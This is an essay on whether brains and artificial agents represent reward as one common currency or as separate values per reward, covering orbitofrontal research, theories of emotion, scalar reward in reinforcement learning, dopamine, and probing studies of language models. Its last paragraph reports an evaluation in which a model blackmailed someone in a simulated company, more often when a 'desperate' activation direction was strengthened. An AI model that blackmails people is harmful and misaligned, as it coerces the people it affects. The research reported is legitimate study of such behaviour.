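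Sripada's reply defends the idea that value exists somewhere in the process, but much of it replaces the original neural claim with different ones. Montague and Berns, and later Levy and Glimcher, proposed that the brain represents the options themselves in one currency to choose between them. A currency that operates only during learning gives no reason to expect such a signal in the OFC at the moment of choice. A currency for choosing between systems compares their reliability and effort, not juice and warmth. Even in decision field theory, which compares options on a single scale, an option's value is not independent of the other options, and Padoa-Schioppa uses that independence to explain transitive choices.

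Sripada still defends the original claim for many ordinary choices, partly based on brain imaging, but that imaging is mostly evidence for a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa himself would not accept evidence from learning as support for the claim. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, quotes him as saying that values in economic choice and in learning theory in principle "have nothing to do with one another".

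Rolls can accept a currency in learning or between systems, because he objects only to one that selects rewards.

### Value within a map of the task

According to task-state theory, the OFC handles value, but its main job is to represent the situations that can arise in a task and how one leads to another. Barack illustrates this with a pedestrian on the south side of a street. If the pedestrian waits, they stay there. If they cross, they have a 0.6 probability of reaching the north side and a 0.4 probability of being hit by a car and ending up in hospital.

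Value is one component of each state. If reaching the north side is worth 10 and ending up in hospital is worth −100, crossing is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34,

so it is better to wait. If the value of one state changes, the pedestrian can make a new decision without learning the map again. The same reasoning explains outcome devaluation, because a monkey that knows which picture leads to a peanut only has to lower the value of the peanut. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* (a human imaging and modelling study) treats satiety as switching off a goal, which at once updates the values of the states that lead to it.

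Some of the evidence concerns states that an animal or person cannot see. Barack describes an experiment by Schuck and colleagues in which people saw overlapping images of a face and a house and judged the age of one of them. The rules required them to remember what they had judged on the previous trial. Activity in the medial OFC contained this hidden information. Monkey OFC neurons also signal which rule is in force, although a rule has no value of its own.

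The effects of OFC damage are hard for both theories to explain. Monkeys with such damage can still learn which new objects bring reward, which is surprising if the region stores values. Padoa-Schioppa can reply that learning uses a different kind of value. The problem for the map theory comes from an experiment by Baxter and colleagues. Monkeys had to choose from one group of pictures four times to earn a reward, then switch to another group, with nothing on the screen to show which stage they had reached. Those with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, so they could keep track of a hidden state without it. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states. Knudsen and Wallis therefore suggest that the OFC sets or updates the values of states, which would explain devaluation without requiring the OFC alone to hold the map.

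Task-state theory preserves much of what Rolls's account needs, because a state that includes a peanut can have a value specific to peanuts, but it assigns that value to the state rather than to the food. The OFC neurons that switched to new juices, or followed whichever offer required more effort, are easier to explain if values attach to whatever distinguishes the options in the current task. Klein-Flügge and colleagues' imaging experiment helps to separate the two ideas because two pictures predicted each food. A signal for the food should be the same for both pictures, while a signal for the full state may differ between them. The human OFC showed both patterns.

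## Whether emotion needs reward-specific value

Reward-specific value may matter for emotion as well as for choice. Rolls (2025) defines emotions in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* as states that arise when a reward or punisher arrives, stops or fails to arrive. If the brain represents each reward's value separately, each reward could also produce its own emotions. It is less safe to infer many values from many emotions, because emotions could differ in other ways.

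### Rolls's theory of emotion

Rolls uses "motivation" for the state of an animal that is working for a reward and "emotion" for its state once it has the outcome. If a monkey has an even chance of getting juice worth 1 to it, its motivational state has a value of 0.5 before the outcome. Afterwards, its emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice came and 0 if it did not. A sight or sound that predicts a reward or punisher can also produce an emotion, as when the sound of a fast-approaching bus causes fear.

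The table below sorts some of his examples by what happens and by valence, the positive or negative character of the resulting state.

| What happens | Typical emotion | Valence | Different cases in the same row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives | Pleasure | Positive | Eating ice cream; a pleasant touch |
| A punisher, or a sign of one, arrives | Fear | Negative | An approaching bus; an angry face |
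| An expected reward stops or fails to arrive | Frustration, anger or sadness | Negative | Missing ice cream; missing a pleasant touch |
| An expected punisher stops or fails to arrive | Relief | Positive | A pain ending; sailing out of danger |

Valence alone separates pleasure from fear, but it groups fear with frustration and pleasure with relief. Comparing what the individual expected with what happened separates all four emotions, and this requires only two numbers. The expected value and outcome are 6 and 0 if a reward worth 6 fails to arrive, and −6 and 0 if a punisher worth −6 fails to arrive. A common currency could therefore produce all four kinds of emotion.

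Common-currency value alone could not produce the emotional differences within a row of the table. A child who expected ice cream and a child who expected a hug might both have an expected value of 6 and a received value of 0, yet Rolls regards missing ice cream as emotionally very different from missing a pleasant touch. In his theory, each reward or punisher has its own version of the table.

He lists other factors that distinguish emotions. A more intense punisher causes more intense fear. Losing a reward tends to cause anger if the individual can do something about it and sadness if not. Something that brings both reward and punishment can cause conflict or guilt. Learned associations matter too, since the same touch on the arm can cause very different emotions depending on who is touching.

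Rolls estimates that genes specify about 100 rewards and punishers, such as a sweet taste or pain. Each can arrive or fail to arrive, which gives 200 combinations before counting the effects of intensity or learning. But not every need has its own reward. An animal short of a particular vitamin may at first show no preference for a food containing it. Some time after the animal eats the food, its condition improves, and it later chooses that food because it associates the taste with the improvement. The animal learns what to eat from a general signal of feeling better, which doesn't identify the missing vitamin.

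Rolls restricts emotion to behaviour that depends on the current value of its goal. Once an action has become a habit, a cue can trigger it even after the reward has lost its value, and he thinks people then show few signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate. He also doesn't think that a rat freezing at a tone paired with a shock is a good model of human emotion, because the freezing is a response to the tone, not an action chosen to reach a goal.

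If emotion accompanies goal-directed behaviour, and such behaviour changes as soon as one reward loses its value, then an emotional state must depend on information about which reward is at stake. As with outcome devaluation, though, the brain could use that information to compute value with a signal that is not itself specific to the reward.

### Needs that feel different

Solms (2019), in *Commentary on Edmund Rolls*, agrees that the brain does not reduce rewards to a common currency, and connects this to how different needs feel. Every affect, meaning a feeling such as hunger, pain or fear, has a valence. Moving away from a state the body needs feels bad, and returning to it feels good. Each affect also has its own quality. Hunger, fatigue and suffocation all feel bad, but in different ways, and the difference identifies what the body needs. If they differed only in how bad they felt,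 a suffocating animal would have a strong reason to act but no indication that it needed air.

This resembles Rolls's argument that an action has to suit its goal, but Solms means something else by "reward". When someone escapes a predator by climbing a tree, Solms counts the feeling of safety as the reward, not the perch in the tree. Rolls uses the word for what an animal works to obtain. If rewards are feelings, and safety feels different from a full stomach, then rewards differ by definition. This leaves open whether separate neurons represent the values of different rewards.

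Solms objects that most of Rolls's examples of emotional decisions concern bodily needs, such as hunger, or sensory affects, such as pain. He considers these the least relevant to economics, and thinks that the emotions that regulate social life matter far more. For these he uses a list of seven needs from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified them largely by stimulating the brains of mammals:

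- seeking, the need to explore;
- lust, the need for sexual partners;
- fear, the need to escape danger;
- rage, the need to destroy whatever causes frustration;
- panic and grief, which come from the need for attachment to a caregiver;
- care, the need to nurture others;
- play, through which young mammals learn social limits and form hierarchies.

Play shows how different these needs can be from a need for food. Young mammals that miss their usual play one day do try to make up for it the next, much as a hungry animal eats more. But the pleasure of play also depends on the partner. According to Solms, the submissive animal keeps playing only if it leads often enough, so the dominant one can lead only about 60% of the time.

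The objection is a little harsh on Rolls's discussion paper, which covers reputation, love and help for relatives. It applies better to the evidence for reward-specific value, which comes mainly from studies using juice in monkeys and food and money in people. Rolls points out that some orbitofrontal neurons respond to the expression or identity of a face. These neurons could help to value social rewards, but their responses don't show that the brain represents the value of company separately from that of food.

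Opponents of a common currency also disagree about how many kinds of emotion there are. Rolls rejects Panksepp's short list and classifies emotions by the particular reward or punisher and what happens to it.

### Valence as a part of every emotion

Emotions can differ even if they all share one kind of value. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that every affective state includes a valence that represents how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. When a person meets a grizzly bear, the brain's appraisal of the danger raises the heart rate, prepares the person to run or freeze, and produces a negative valence. Grief involves different appraisals, bodily changes and urges. Fear and grief could therefore have exactly the same valence and still be different emotions.

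Carruthers thinks people also use valence to make intuitive choices. They imagine each option, respond with some degree of positive or negative valence, and usually choose the option with the best overall valence. He first calls valence a common currency, then prefers Rolls's term "common scale", though his reason differs from Rolls's. Because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, Carruthers concludes that they are two kinds of magnitude, not two halves of one line with zero in the middle. A pleasure of strength 7 can outweigh a pain of strength 3, but they are amounts of different things. This gives the brain two kinds of value, and positive valence of strength 7 could come from either ice cream or a hug, whereas Rolls needs a separate kind of value for each reward.

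The psychologists James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett developed theories of core affect, which combine valence with arousal, the degree to which the body is activated. *Affect, desire and interpretation* illustrates the four combinations with excited anticipation (positive, high arousal), relaxed happiness (positive, low arousal), anxiety (negative, high arousal) and despair (negative, low arousal).

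Some very different emotions are close together on this grid. Terror and rage are both negative and highly aroused, but fear makes people see more risk and anger makes them see less (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013, *Levels of Valence*). Ratings of photographs have a similar limitation. In a widely used set described in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (Walle and Dukes, 2023), a dead body pulled through a street scores 1.98 for valence on a nine-point scale, and a toilet full of vomit scores 1.89. Yet the first picture might cause horror or sadness and the second disgust.

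In Barrett's theory, the brain constructs an emotion from core affect and its context, so a street and a toilet could produce different emotions from the same valence and arousal. Rolls objects that this gives no systematic account of which emotion will occur. He cites an experiment in which people received adrenaline or noradrenaline and then met an actor. Their emotion depended on whether the actor insulted them or played with a hula hoop, while the hormone affected only the emotion's strength. This is good evidence that arousal doesn't determine which emotion a person has, but it also fits Barrett's view that emotion depends heavily on context.

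Statistical evidence also supports her side. Shuman and colleagues report that in analyses of emotion words, facial expressions or people's descriptions of their feelings, valence repeatedly explains more of the variation than any other dimension. Rolls rightly replies that the few factors that explain most of the variation need not classify emotions completely. The finding shows that emotions have something important in common, but two emotions can share a valence and still differ in ways that matter to the person having them.

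Researchers also disagree about what valence is. Walle and Dukes surveyed 175 people, mostly specialists in emotion, and 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad" as the best description. But when they rated each description from 0 to 100, whether something helps or hinders a goal and the tendency to approach or avoid something each averaged about 40. Respondents disagreed about how many dimensions valence has.

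Shuman and colleagues try to reconcile the positions by placing valence at two levels. At the lower level, a person evaluates how pleasant a situation is, whether it serves their goals, how much power they have over it, whether it fits their sense of who they are, and whether it is morally good. At the higher level, the brain combines these evaluations into one overall valence that it can use to choose. Someone reading Facebook at work might find it fun (5) and good for friendships (2), but bad for getting work done (−3) and morally wrong (−1). A simple sum would give an overall valence of 3. The brain might also use a shortcut, such as rejecting anything immoral before considering pleasure.

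An experiment by Cabanac, which Shuman and colleagues describe, supports the idea of an overall sum. People on a treadmill separately rated the discomfort in their chest and legs. In another session they could adjust the speed at different slopes, or the slope at different speeds. Their choices followed the sum of the two. This is a narrow test because both kinds of discomfort came from the same exercise, but it shows that people can trade off feelings they can also tell apart.

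These kinds of valence are not reward-specific values. They can explain why someone on a diet feels both pleasure and guilt about a single reward, such as ice cream. But ice cream and a hug could score the same on all five evaluations, and missing one would still differ from missing the other.

### One number with a label

Rolls has in mind a list of value signals, which his discussion paper calls "separate scalar variables for each type of reward". An animal that expects only food might have the values (food 6, water 0, company 0). A simpler brain could represent one number and a label for its source, such as (6, "food"). Solms and Carruthers both describe something close to this. For Solms, a feeling has a valence plus a quality that identifies the need, and for Carruthers, valence attaches to whatever the person is perceiving, remembering or imagining. Solms had already made the point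 more abstractly in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, which compares the separation of different needs to colour coding.

When there is only one reward, the labelled number contains as much information as the list. The two disappointed children would have (6, "ice cream") and (6, "hug"), so each one's frustration could lead them to look for the right thing. If hunger doubled the value of food, the brain could look for the label "food" and change 6 to 12. So as long as each emotion concerns one reward at a time, a wide range of emotions does not prove that the brain has many different kinds of value.

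The equivalence breaks down when someone expects several rewards at once. Take two people who are each looking forward to dinner with a friend:

| | Value of the food | Value of the company | Labelled number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 4 | 10, "dinner with a friend" |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10, "dinner with a friend" |

If both friends cancel but the food still arrives, Anna loses 4 and Ben loses 6. Their labelled numbers were the same, so those numbers can't account for Ben being more disappointed. A longer label, "food and company", would not help because it omits the amounts. Attaching an amount to each part would solve the problem, but the result would be a list of separate values.

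A single total can also hide an emotion completely. If Anna's friend is better company than she expected by 3, and the food is worse than she expected by 3, the total is still the 10 she expected, but she would probably be pleased with her friend and disappointed with the food.

Carruthers's two kinds of valence would handle this case better, because they could represent 3 units of good and 3 of bad. But they would give the same result if the food had been better and the company worse. Mixed feelings are therefore evidence against a single overall valence, but not necessarily for a separate value for each reward.

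A change in one need causes a similar problem. For an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, an orange might provide 3 units of value as food and 3 as water, while a piece of bread provides 6 as food and none as water. The value of each is

value = (hunger × food) + (thirst × water).

With hunger and thirst both at 1, the orange and the bread are each worth 6. If thirst rises to 2, the orange is worth 3 + (2 × 3) = 9 and the bread is still worth 6. An animal that had stored only (6, "orange") and (6, "bread") could not work this out, because neither label shows how much of the 6 came from water. It would have to learn the orange's new value by eating one while thirsty.

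*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the same principle to explain how animals' preferences change with hunger and thirst. The model learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights those values by the animal's current needs. The weighted values can still add up to a single total for choosing, so separate values at one stage are compatible with a common currency at the next.

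A brain with one labelled number might avoid these problems by considering one reward at a time. Anna could imagine the dinner without her friend and arrive at a value of 6, then imagine the company alone and arrive at 4. Carruthers says people can often separate the good and bad properties of something by switching their attention between them. Some researchers have argued that mixed feelings are really positive and negative feelings that alternate quickly, although Shuman and colleagues think better measurements support the view that people feel both at once.

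*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* notes that animals in nature are often hungry and thirsty at once, yet pursue one goal coherently instead of getting stuck between the two. But while an animal eats, its brain or body must keep a record of its thirst. Similarly, Anna can work out the value of the dinner without her friend only if her brain has information about the value of the food alone. Emotions about several rewards therefore require reward-specific information, including amounts, though the brain may not need to keep a separate value signal constantly active for every reward.

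### What an emotion does and how it feels

An emotion's function is what it does, such as directing a search or making an animal try harder. Reward identity matters to that function. Rolls (2014), in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, notes that an emotional state may last long after an animal fails to reach a goal, so that the state can direct further action. Frustration with no connection to ice cream might make a child try harder at something, but it would not lead the child to look for ice cream.

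Researchers can study an emotion's function without knowing how it feels. *Animal emotion* observes that Rolls's definition comes close to a procedure for measuring emotion, because it relies on what an animal will work for. The definition therefore applies to both people and other species. Rolls accepts that the emotional states behind goal-directed actions may not be conscious. A monkey could therefore have different states for missing juice and missing company, with different effects on its behaviour, even if neither felt like anything.

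Rolls has a separate theory of feelings. When a plan with many steps fails, the brain needs a system that can examine the plan and correct the faulty step. Rolls hypothesizes that thinking about one's own thoughts in this way feels like something, and that emotional states become conscious when this system deals with them. In support, he cites evidence that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex reduces the emotions people report, and that activity there rises in proportion to how pleasant they find a taste, an odour or a touch.

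These findings connect the orbitofrontal cortex to feeling, but not to the differences between kinds of feeling, because pleasantness ratings measure only how good something feels. If ice cream and a touch on the arm both score 6, a valence signal with no information about its source would fit the ratings as well as a reward-specific signal would.

The difference between those two feelings could come from the senses. Rolls notes that people can describe the properties and intensity of a stimulus whether or not it is currently pleasant. After a large dessert, ice cream still tastes sweet and cold but is no longer pleasant. In an experiment that Rolls describes, people found the same odour more pleasant when a screen showed the words "cheddar cheese" than when it showed "body odor". If sensation and pleasantness can change separately, eating ice cream and feeling a touch could differ in sensation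 while sharing one kind of pleasantness.

This explanation works less well for grief or loneliness, which have no taste or texture. Bodily signals may explain part of how these emotions differ, but Rolls reports that measurements such as heart rate and breathing can roughly distinguish anger from fear and do little to separate more similar emotions. The remaining possible explanations are how the person interprets the situation, what they feel an urge to do, and possibly a value specific to the person they have lost. Solms's objection is important here because the emotions that sensation explains least well also have the least evidence about value signals.

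Defenders of a common currency can accept that feelings differ. Sripada defines value by its effect on decisions and sets aside its connection to pleasure and pain, which he considers complex and dependent on context. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* likewise describes the exact relationship between felt pleasantness and learning from reward as unclear. The brain could use a single value to choose between company and food while other processes make loneliness feel different from hunger.

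To test whether reward-specific value contributes to the quality of a feeling, an experimenter would have to change the value of one reward while keeping the sensation and the person's interpretation of the situation as constant as possible. Shared valence would be enough to explain a feeling that only became stronger or weaker, but reward-specific value would better explain a change in the kind of feeling. Pleasantness ratings could not detect a change in kind, so participants would also have to judge how similar the feelings were.

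## What agents trained on a scalar reward can represent

Most artificial agents that learn by reinforcement get a single number as their reward, but they may still be able to represent separate values like those Rolls attributes to the brain. Suppose a simulated animal earns 3 points for a meal that contains two units of food and one of water. A learning algorithm uses the 3 as a training signal to adjust the agent's connections, and the agent's critic, which predicts future reward, may also output a 3. But the agent's internal state may consist of hundreds of numbers, some of which could vary with the amount of food and others with the amount of water.

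### Networks that learned exchange rates from points

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang used a scalar reward to train 20 simulated networks to choose between goods. Each network had 256 interconnected neurons, four fifths of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory. Separate inputs gave the quantity and probability of each good, but none gave its value per unit. The reward after each choice was the chosen good's quantity times its value per unit, or zero if an uncertain good failed to arrive.

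Every network learned five tasks. In the simplest, it chose between different quantities of two goods. The other four made delivery uncertain, offered bundles of two goods each, offered three goods at once, or presented two goods one after the other, so the network had to remember the first. Training continued until the network picked the most valuable offer on at least 90% of completed trials.

The exchange rates inferred from the networks' choices closely matched the values the researchers had set. All 20 networks also developed the three groups of neurons known from monkeys, which signal offer value, chosen value and the choice itself. Their signals peaked in that order. A scalar reward is therefore enough to train a network in which some neurons track the value of only one good.

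However, each good had its own input channels, so the networks did not have to learn from reward to tell the goods apart. A neuron that received most of its input from one good's channels would track that good under almost any training signal. A harder test would show the network pictures, so that it had to learn which features identify a good.

To find out where the networks stored their preferences, the researchers trained 50 more on the task with uncertain delivery, varying the value of one good from network to network. Networks that preferred that good more had stronger input connections for its quantity (R² = 0.84). When the researchers cut the connections among a trained network's neurons, it could no longer choose, but its neurons still carried information about value. The exchange rates therefore act on the inputs, before the network compares the goods.

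Many neurons received about equal input from both offers, and at this stage the population mainly represented the sum and the difference of the two values. If the offers are worth 6 and 3, the sum is 9 and the difference is 3. Adding these and halving the result gives 6, and subtracting 6 from the sum gives 3. The population's activity can therefore specify both values even if most of its neurons mix them.

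By the end of the offer period, less of this information was prominent. The researchers measured how many dimensions the activity had with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If their variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100 ÷ 82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

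The participation ratio was about 2 when the networks chose between two options and about 3 when they chose among three. The largest dimension of the activity tracked the value of the chosen option, whichever good it was, and the second largest tracked which option the network had chosen. The bundle task is the most informative because it involved four goods, yet the activity had only about two dimensions. The networks seem to have added up the values of each bundle's contents and kept the total with a label, much like (10, "dinner with a friend"). But the participation ratio mostly reflects large signals, so the networks could also have kept weaker signals for the individual goods.

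The critic's output was even less specific. It followed the value of the chosen option and did not distinguish between the goods.

### What a single prediction loses

The networks had no input for hunger or thirst. If one good suddenly lost its value, a network would keep choosing it until further training changed its connections. This problem is clearest in a critic that stores one prediction for each option. Suppose option X brings two units of food and one of water, option Y brings one of food and two of water, and a unit of either is worth 1 at first. The agent then eats until a unit of food is worth only 0.1.

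| | Food | Water | Value before the meal | Value after the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | (0.1 × 2) + 1 = 1.2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | (0.1 × 1) + 2 = 2.1 |

A critic that stored only a value of 3 for each option has to try the options again, like the animal that stored only one number each for the orange and the bread. If it corrects a tenth of its error each time, its prediction for X falls from 3 to 2.82 after one try, and it takes 28 tries to come within 0.1 of the right value, 1.2.

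A critic that predicts food and water separately can compute the new values at once. Millidge and colleagues give the general formula as

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …,

where x is the agent's situation, Vᵢ(x) is the amount of reward i that the agent can expect from there, and mᵢ is its current need for that reward. Future rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones. The agent learns each prediction from its own error,

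errorᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x),

where rᵢ is the amount of reward i that has just arrived, x′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount on the future. If the needs never change, the weighted total is the same as the value that a scalar critic would learn. The two kinds of critic differ only once a need changes.

Rats can adjust to a need they have never had before. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues describe, rats learned that one lever signalled a sweet solution and another signalled an extremely salty one, which they disliked. The experimenters then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting the salt in this new state. In the model, the weight for salt is negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little. If the lever predicts 5 units of salt, its value changes from −5 to 5 as the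 weight goes from −1 to 1.

A scalar critic could do the same job if it received the agent's needs as an input and had learned how they affect value. It could output 3 for X before the meal and 1.2 afterwards. Its training reward would also have to vary with need, or there would be no such effect to learn. A simple table would need a separate entry for every combination of option and need, and would have no entry for a rat's first experience of salt deprivation. A neural network might do better by learning a rule close to the formula above. To do so, it would have to use the amounts of food and water separately before combining them into one output.

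Millidge and colleagues point out that this takes longer to learn, because the agent must discover how needs affect value, and that nothing guarantees correct predictions for a need the agent has never had. Their model avoids the problem partly because the modeller has to specify the kinds of reward in advance and the total has to be a weighted sum.

An agent could also adjust at once without separate predictions. It could plan with a model of what leads to what, or it could learn a successor representation, which is a table of how often each situation follows each other one, and combine this with the new rewards. In a simulated room with 36 positions and three kinds of object, the successor table held 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while the separate predictions held only 36 × 3 = 108. The two agents performed about equally well. The advantage of the larger table is that it can handle any new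 reward, including one that nobody foresaw.

### The argument over scalar reward

In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether a single number can express everything an agent should want. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regarded methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replied that they meant a scalar reward and disputed that it would suffice.

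*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the main result of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling and colleagues: a reward function can capture a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and one further axiom. This excludes goals that cannot be traded off against each other. If a university department really cannot say how much research would make up for worse teaching, no scalar reward describes what it wants.

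The result concerns which goals a designer can write down as a reward, and it does not settle what an agent represents after training. The agent that chose between X and Y had a valid scalar goal both before and after its meal, but it still did better with separate predictions. An agent given separate rewards could also learn to merge them.

Designers still often add several objectives together. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) includes an example from search agents, which are AI systems that look up information before they answer a question. In one version of the training,

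reward = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress,

where both parts run from 0 to 1. The weight of 0.25 ensures that a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one, however good the search was. The second part is useful when several attempts at a question receive the same answer score, because it still shows which of them searched better.

The sum has the same drawback as the critic's 3. A perfect answer with no retrieval progress earns 1, and so does an answer that scores 0.75 after a perfect search. The learning algorithm can't determine from that number whether the agent should improve its searching or its answering. But the agent could represent search progress and answer quality separately, since the documents it finds and the answer it writes are both in the text it processes.

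### A separate learner for each need

Several simulations have compared agents that learn from one combined reward with agents that learn about each need separately. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) placed agents on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each of its four corners. Each agent had four internal levels, such as stores of food and water. A level rose when the agent reached the matching resource and otherwise slowly fell. The agent had to keep all four levels near a target of 5.

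One agent had a single network and a single reward for bringing four levels closer to their targets overall. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward for only one level. Every network received information about the agent's surroundings and all four levels, and the two agents had about the same total number of adjustable connections.

The modular agent chose by adding its networks' ratings of each movement. If the food network rated north at 5 and south at 1, and the water network rated them at 2 and 4, the totals would be 7 and 5 and the agent would go north. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the needs as competing when the agent selects an action. Since the agent adds the ratings, they must be on a common scale, and the totals do not show how much each need contributed. The design keeps values separate during learning and combines them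 in a common currency to choose an action.

The single-reward agent learned to keep its levels near their targets, so a scalar reward was sufficient for the task. The modular agent stabilised its levels sooner and needed almost no random exploration, probably because each network moved the agent to places where the others would not have moved it. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, a value the agents had never experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single-reward agent's drifted and did not clearly recover.

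The comparison was fair in most respects. The researchers even tuned how much the agents discounted future rewards to suit the single-reward agent. But the two rewards also differed in a way that had nothing to do with separation. With dᵢ as the distance of a level from its target, the single-reward agent worked to reduce

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while the four separate rewards together amounted to reducing

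d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄².

If two levels are 3 and 4 away from their targets and the others are on target, the first expression gives about 18.4 and the second 25. The first gives more weight to the largest shortfall. Some of the modular agent's advantage may have come from this difference.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) found the same advantages in a larger set of simulations, across a variety of environments. The modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased. These results suggest why evolution might favour learning about each need separately, but they don't show that brains work this way, or that an agent with a single reward could not develop separate values by itself.

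### Dopamine signals with more than one dimension

If dopamine is the brain's main training signal for reward, recordings from dopamine neurons can help show whether that signal is a scalar. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* sets out the classical account, in which these neurons signal the difference between predicted and received reward and give the same kind of response to different rewarding events. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call this one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not an uncontroversial one.

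Millidge and colleagues looked for signs of reward type in a small set of recordings by Lak and colleagues. A monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana, and its choices showed that it liked the largest amount of juice and the largest amount of banana best. If all the neurons carried one common signal, they should have responded strongly to both of these pictures, and those that responded most to one should have responded most to the other. However, the correlation between the two responses across the 19 neurons was close to zero, and two neurons fired substantially less after the picture for the largest amount of banana.

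Every neuron's activity rose with value, but in 7 of the 19 the effect of value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the significance level the researchers used, about one neuron would show this by chance. Most neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of the two prediction errors, in varying proportions, and they were not divided into a food group and a drink group.

A network can still learn separate values for different rewards when each dopamine neuron signals a mixture of their errors. Suppose one neuron's response is 0.8 times the food error plus 0.2 times the water error, and another's is 0.3 times the food error plus 0.7 times the water error. An unexpected unit of food produces the responses (0.8, 0.3), and an unexpected unit of water produces (0.2, 0.7). In a simulation with random mixtures and random connections, Millidge and colleagues' network learned the correct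 values for both rewards. They add that a single dopamine neuron's fibres reach on average only about 2.7% of the striatum on their side of the brain, so different parts of the striatum could receive different mixtures.

This evidence comes from one monkey and needs repeating, but other experiments also count against a purely scalar signal. Millidge and colleagues cite recordings in which separate groups of dopamine neurons became more active after food or water entered the stomach. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. The dopamine signal that Greenstreet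 and colleagues recorded during movement also does not depend on reward.

These findings weaken one of Sripada's arguments for a common currency, that rewards must reach the learning rule as numbers on one scale. That is true of the standard algorithm, but the brain may learn about food and water partly from separate error signals. The findings also limit what one can conclude about brains from agents with a scalar reward, because the learners and their training signals may both differ.

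### Value and emotion concepts in language models

Language models are harder to interpret because reward is only part of their training. A model first learns to predict human text, and developers then adjust it, often with scalar rewards. If the model has separate representations of fear and grief, it could have acquired them from text about frightened and grieving people.

The best evidence for something like a common currency in these models comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two models choose between pairs of tasks, such as mathematics problems and writing requests, and computed a value for each task from the choices. They then looked for a direction in each model's internal activity, a weighted sum of many activity levels, that predicted those values. The predictions correlated with the values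 of new tasks at 0.87 in one model and 0.94 in the other. They were nearly as good for tasks on topics that the researchers had left out when fitting the direction.

In the smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the direction also influenced choice. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activity at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. The model then chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. The same direction worked for many kinds of task, as a common currency should, but its effect depended on which task's words it was added to, so the value was still attached to an option.

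Instructions such as "you adore cheese" changed the model's choices of tasks about cheese, and the direction closely predicted these changes. The model must have distinguished cheese from other subjects before the change reached the general signal, as with reward-specific satiety in neurons.

Williams (2026) notes two limits of this result in *Do bots feel bad?*. Removing the direction barely changed the smaller model's ordinary choices, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism, and adding it did not affect the larger model's choices. A single scale may also be too simple to describe model preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that when models compared every pair of items in each of four sets, several underlying rankings predicted their answers better than one. But two of the sets tested facts about city populations and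 atomic half-lives, so several rankings need not mean several kinds of reward.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov studied the effects of reward more directly, in an experiment that Williams describes. They trained a small language model to move through a maze of emoji tiles, where one emoji brought a positive reward and another a negative one. After training, moves onto the two kinds of tile produced activity in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a single scale from bad to good. The same scale tracked whether the model had answered unrelated questions correctly. Pushing the activity towards the bad end made the model doubt its answers, go back over its reasoning and refuse more requests.

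Han and colleagues compare this scale to the common currency that Levy and Glimcher proposed. But shifting the activity had the same effects in a model that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used an existing scale. The maze also had only one kind of good tile. An experiment with a food tile and a water tile, whose values changed with need, could show whether the model represented the two separately.

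Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found much finer distinctions. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read sets of short stories, each set about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the model's average activity during the stories about it and subtracted the average during the other stories, which gave a direction for that emotion. The main dimension along which these directions differed had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are.

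These directions affect behaviour in different ways, which valence alone can't explain. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which the model could blackmail someone in a simulated company. It did so 22% of the time, but 72% of the time when the researchers strengthened the direction for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm". Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, though the two have opposite valence.

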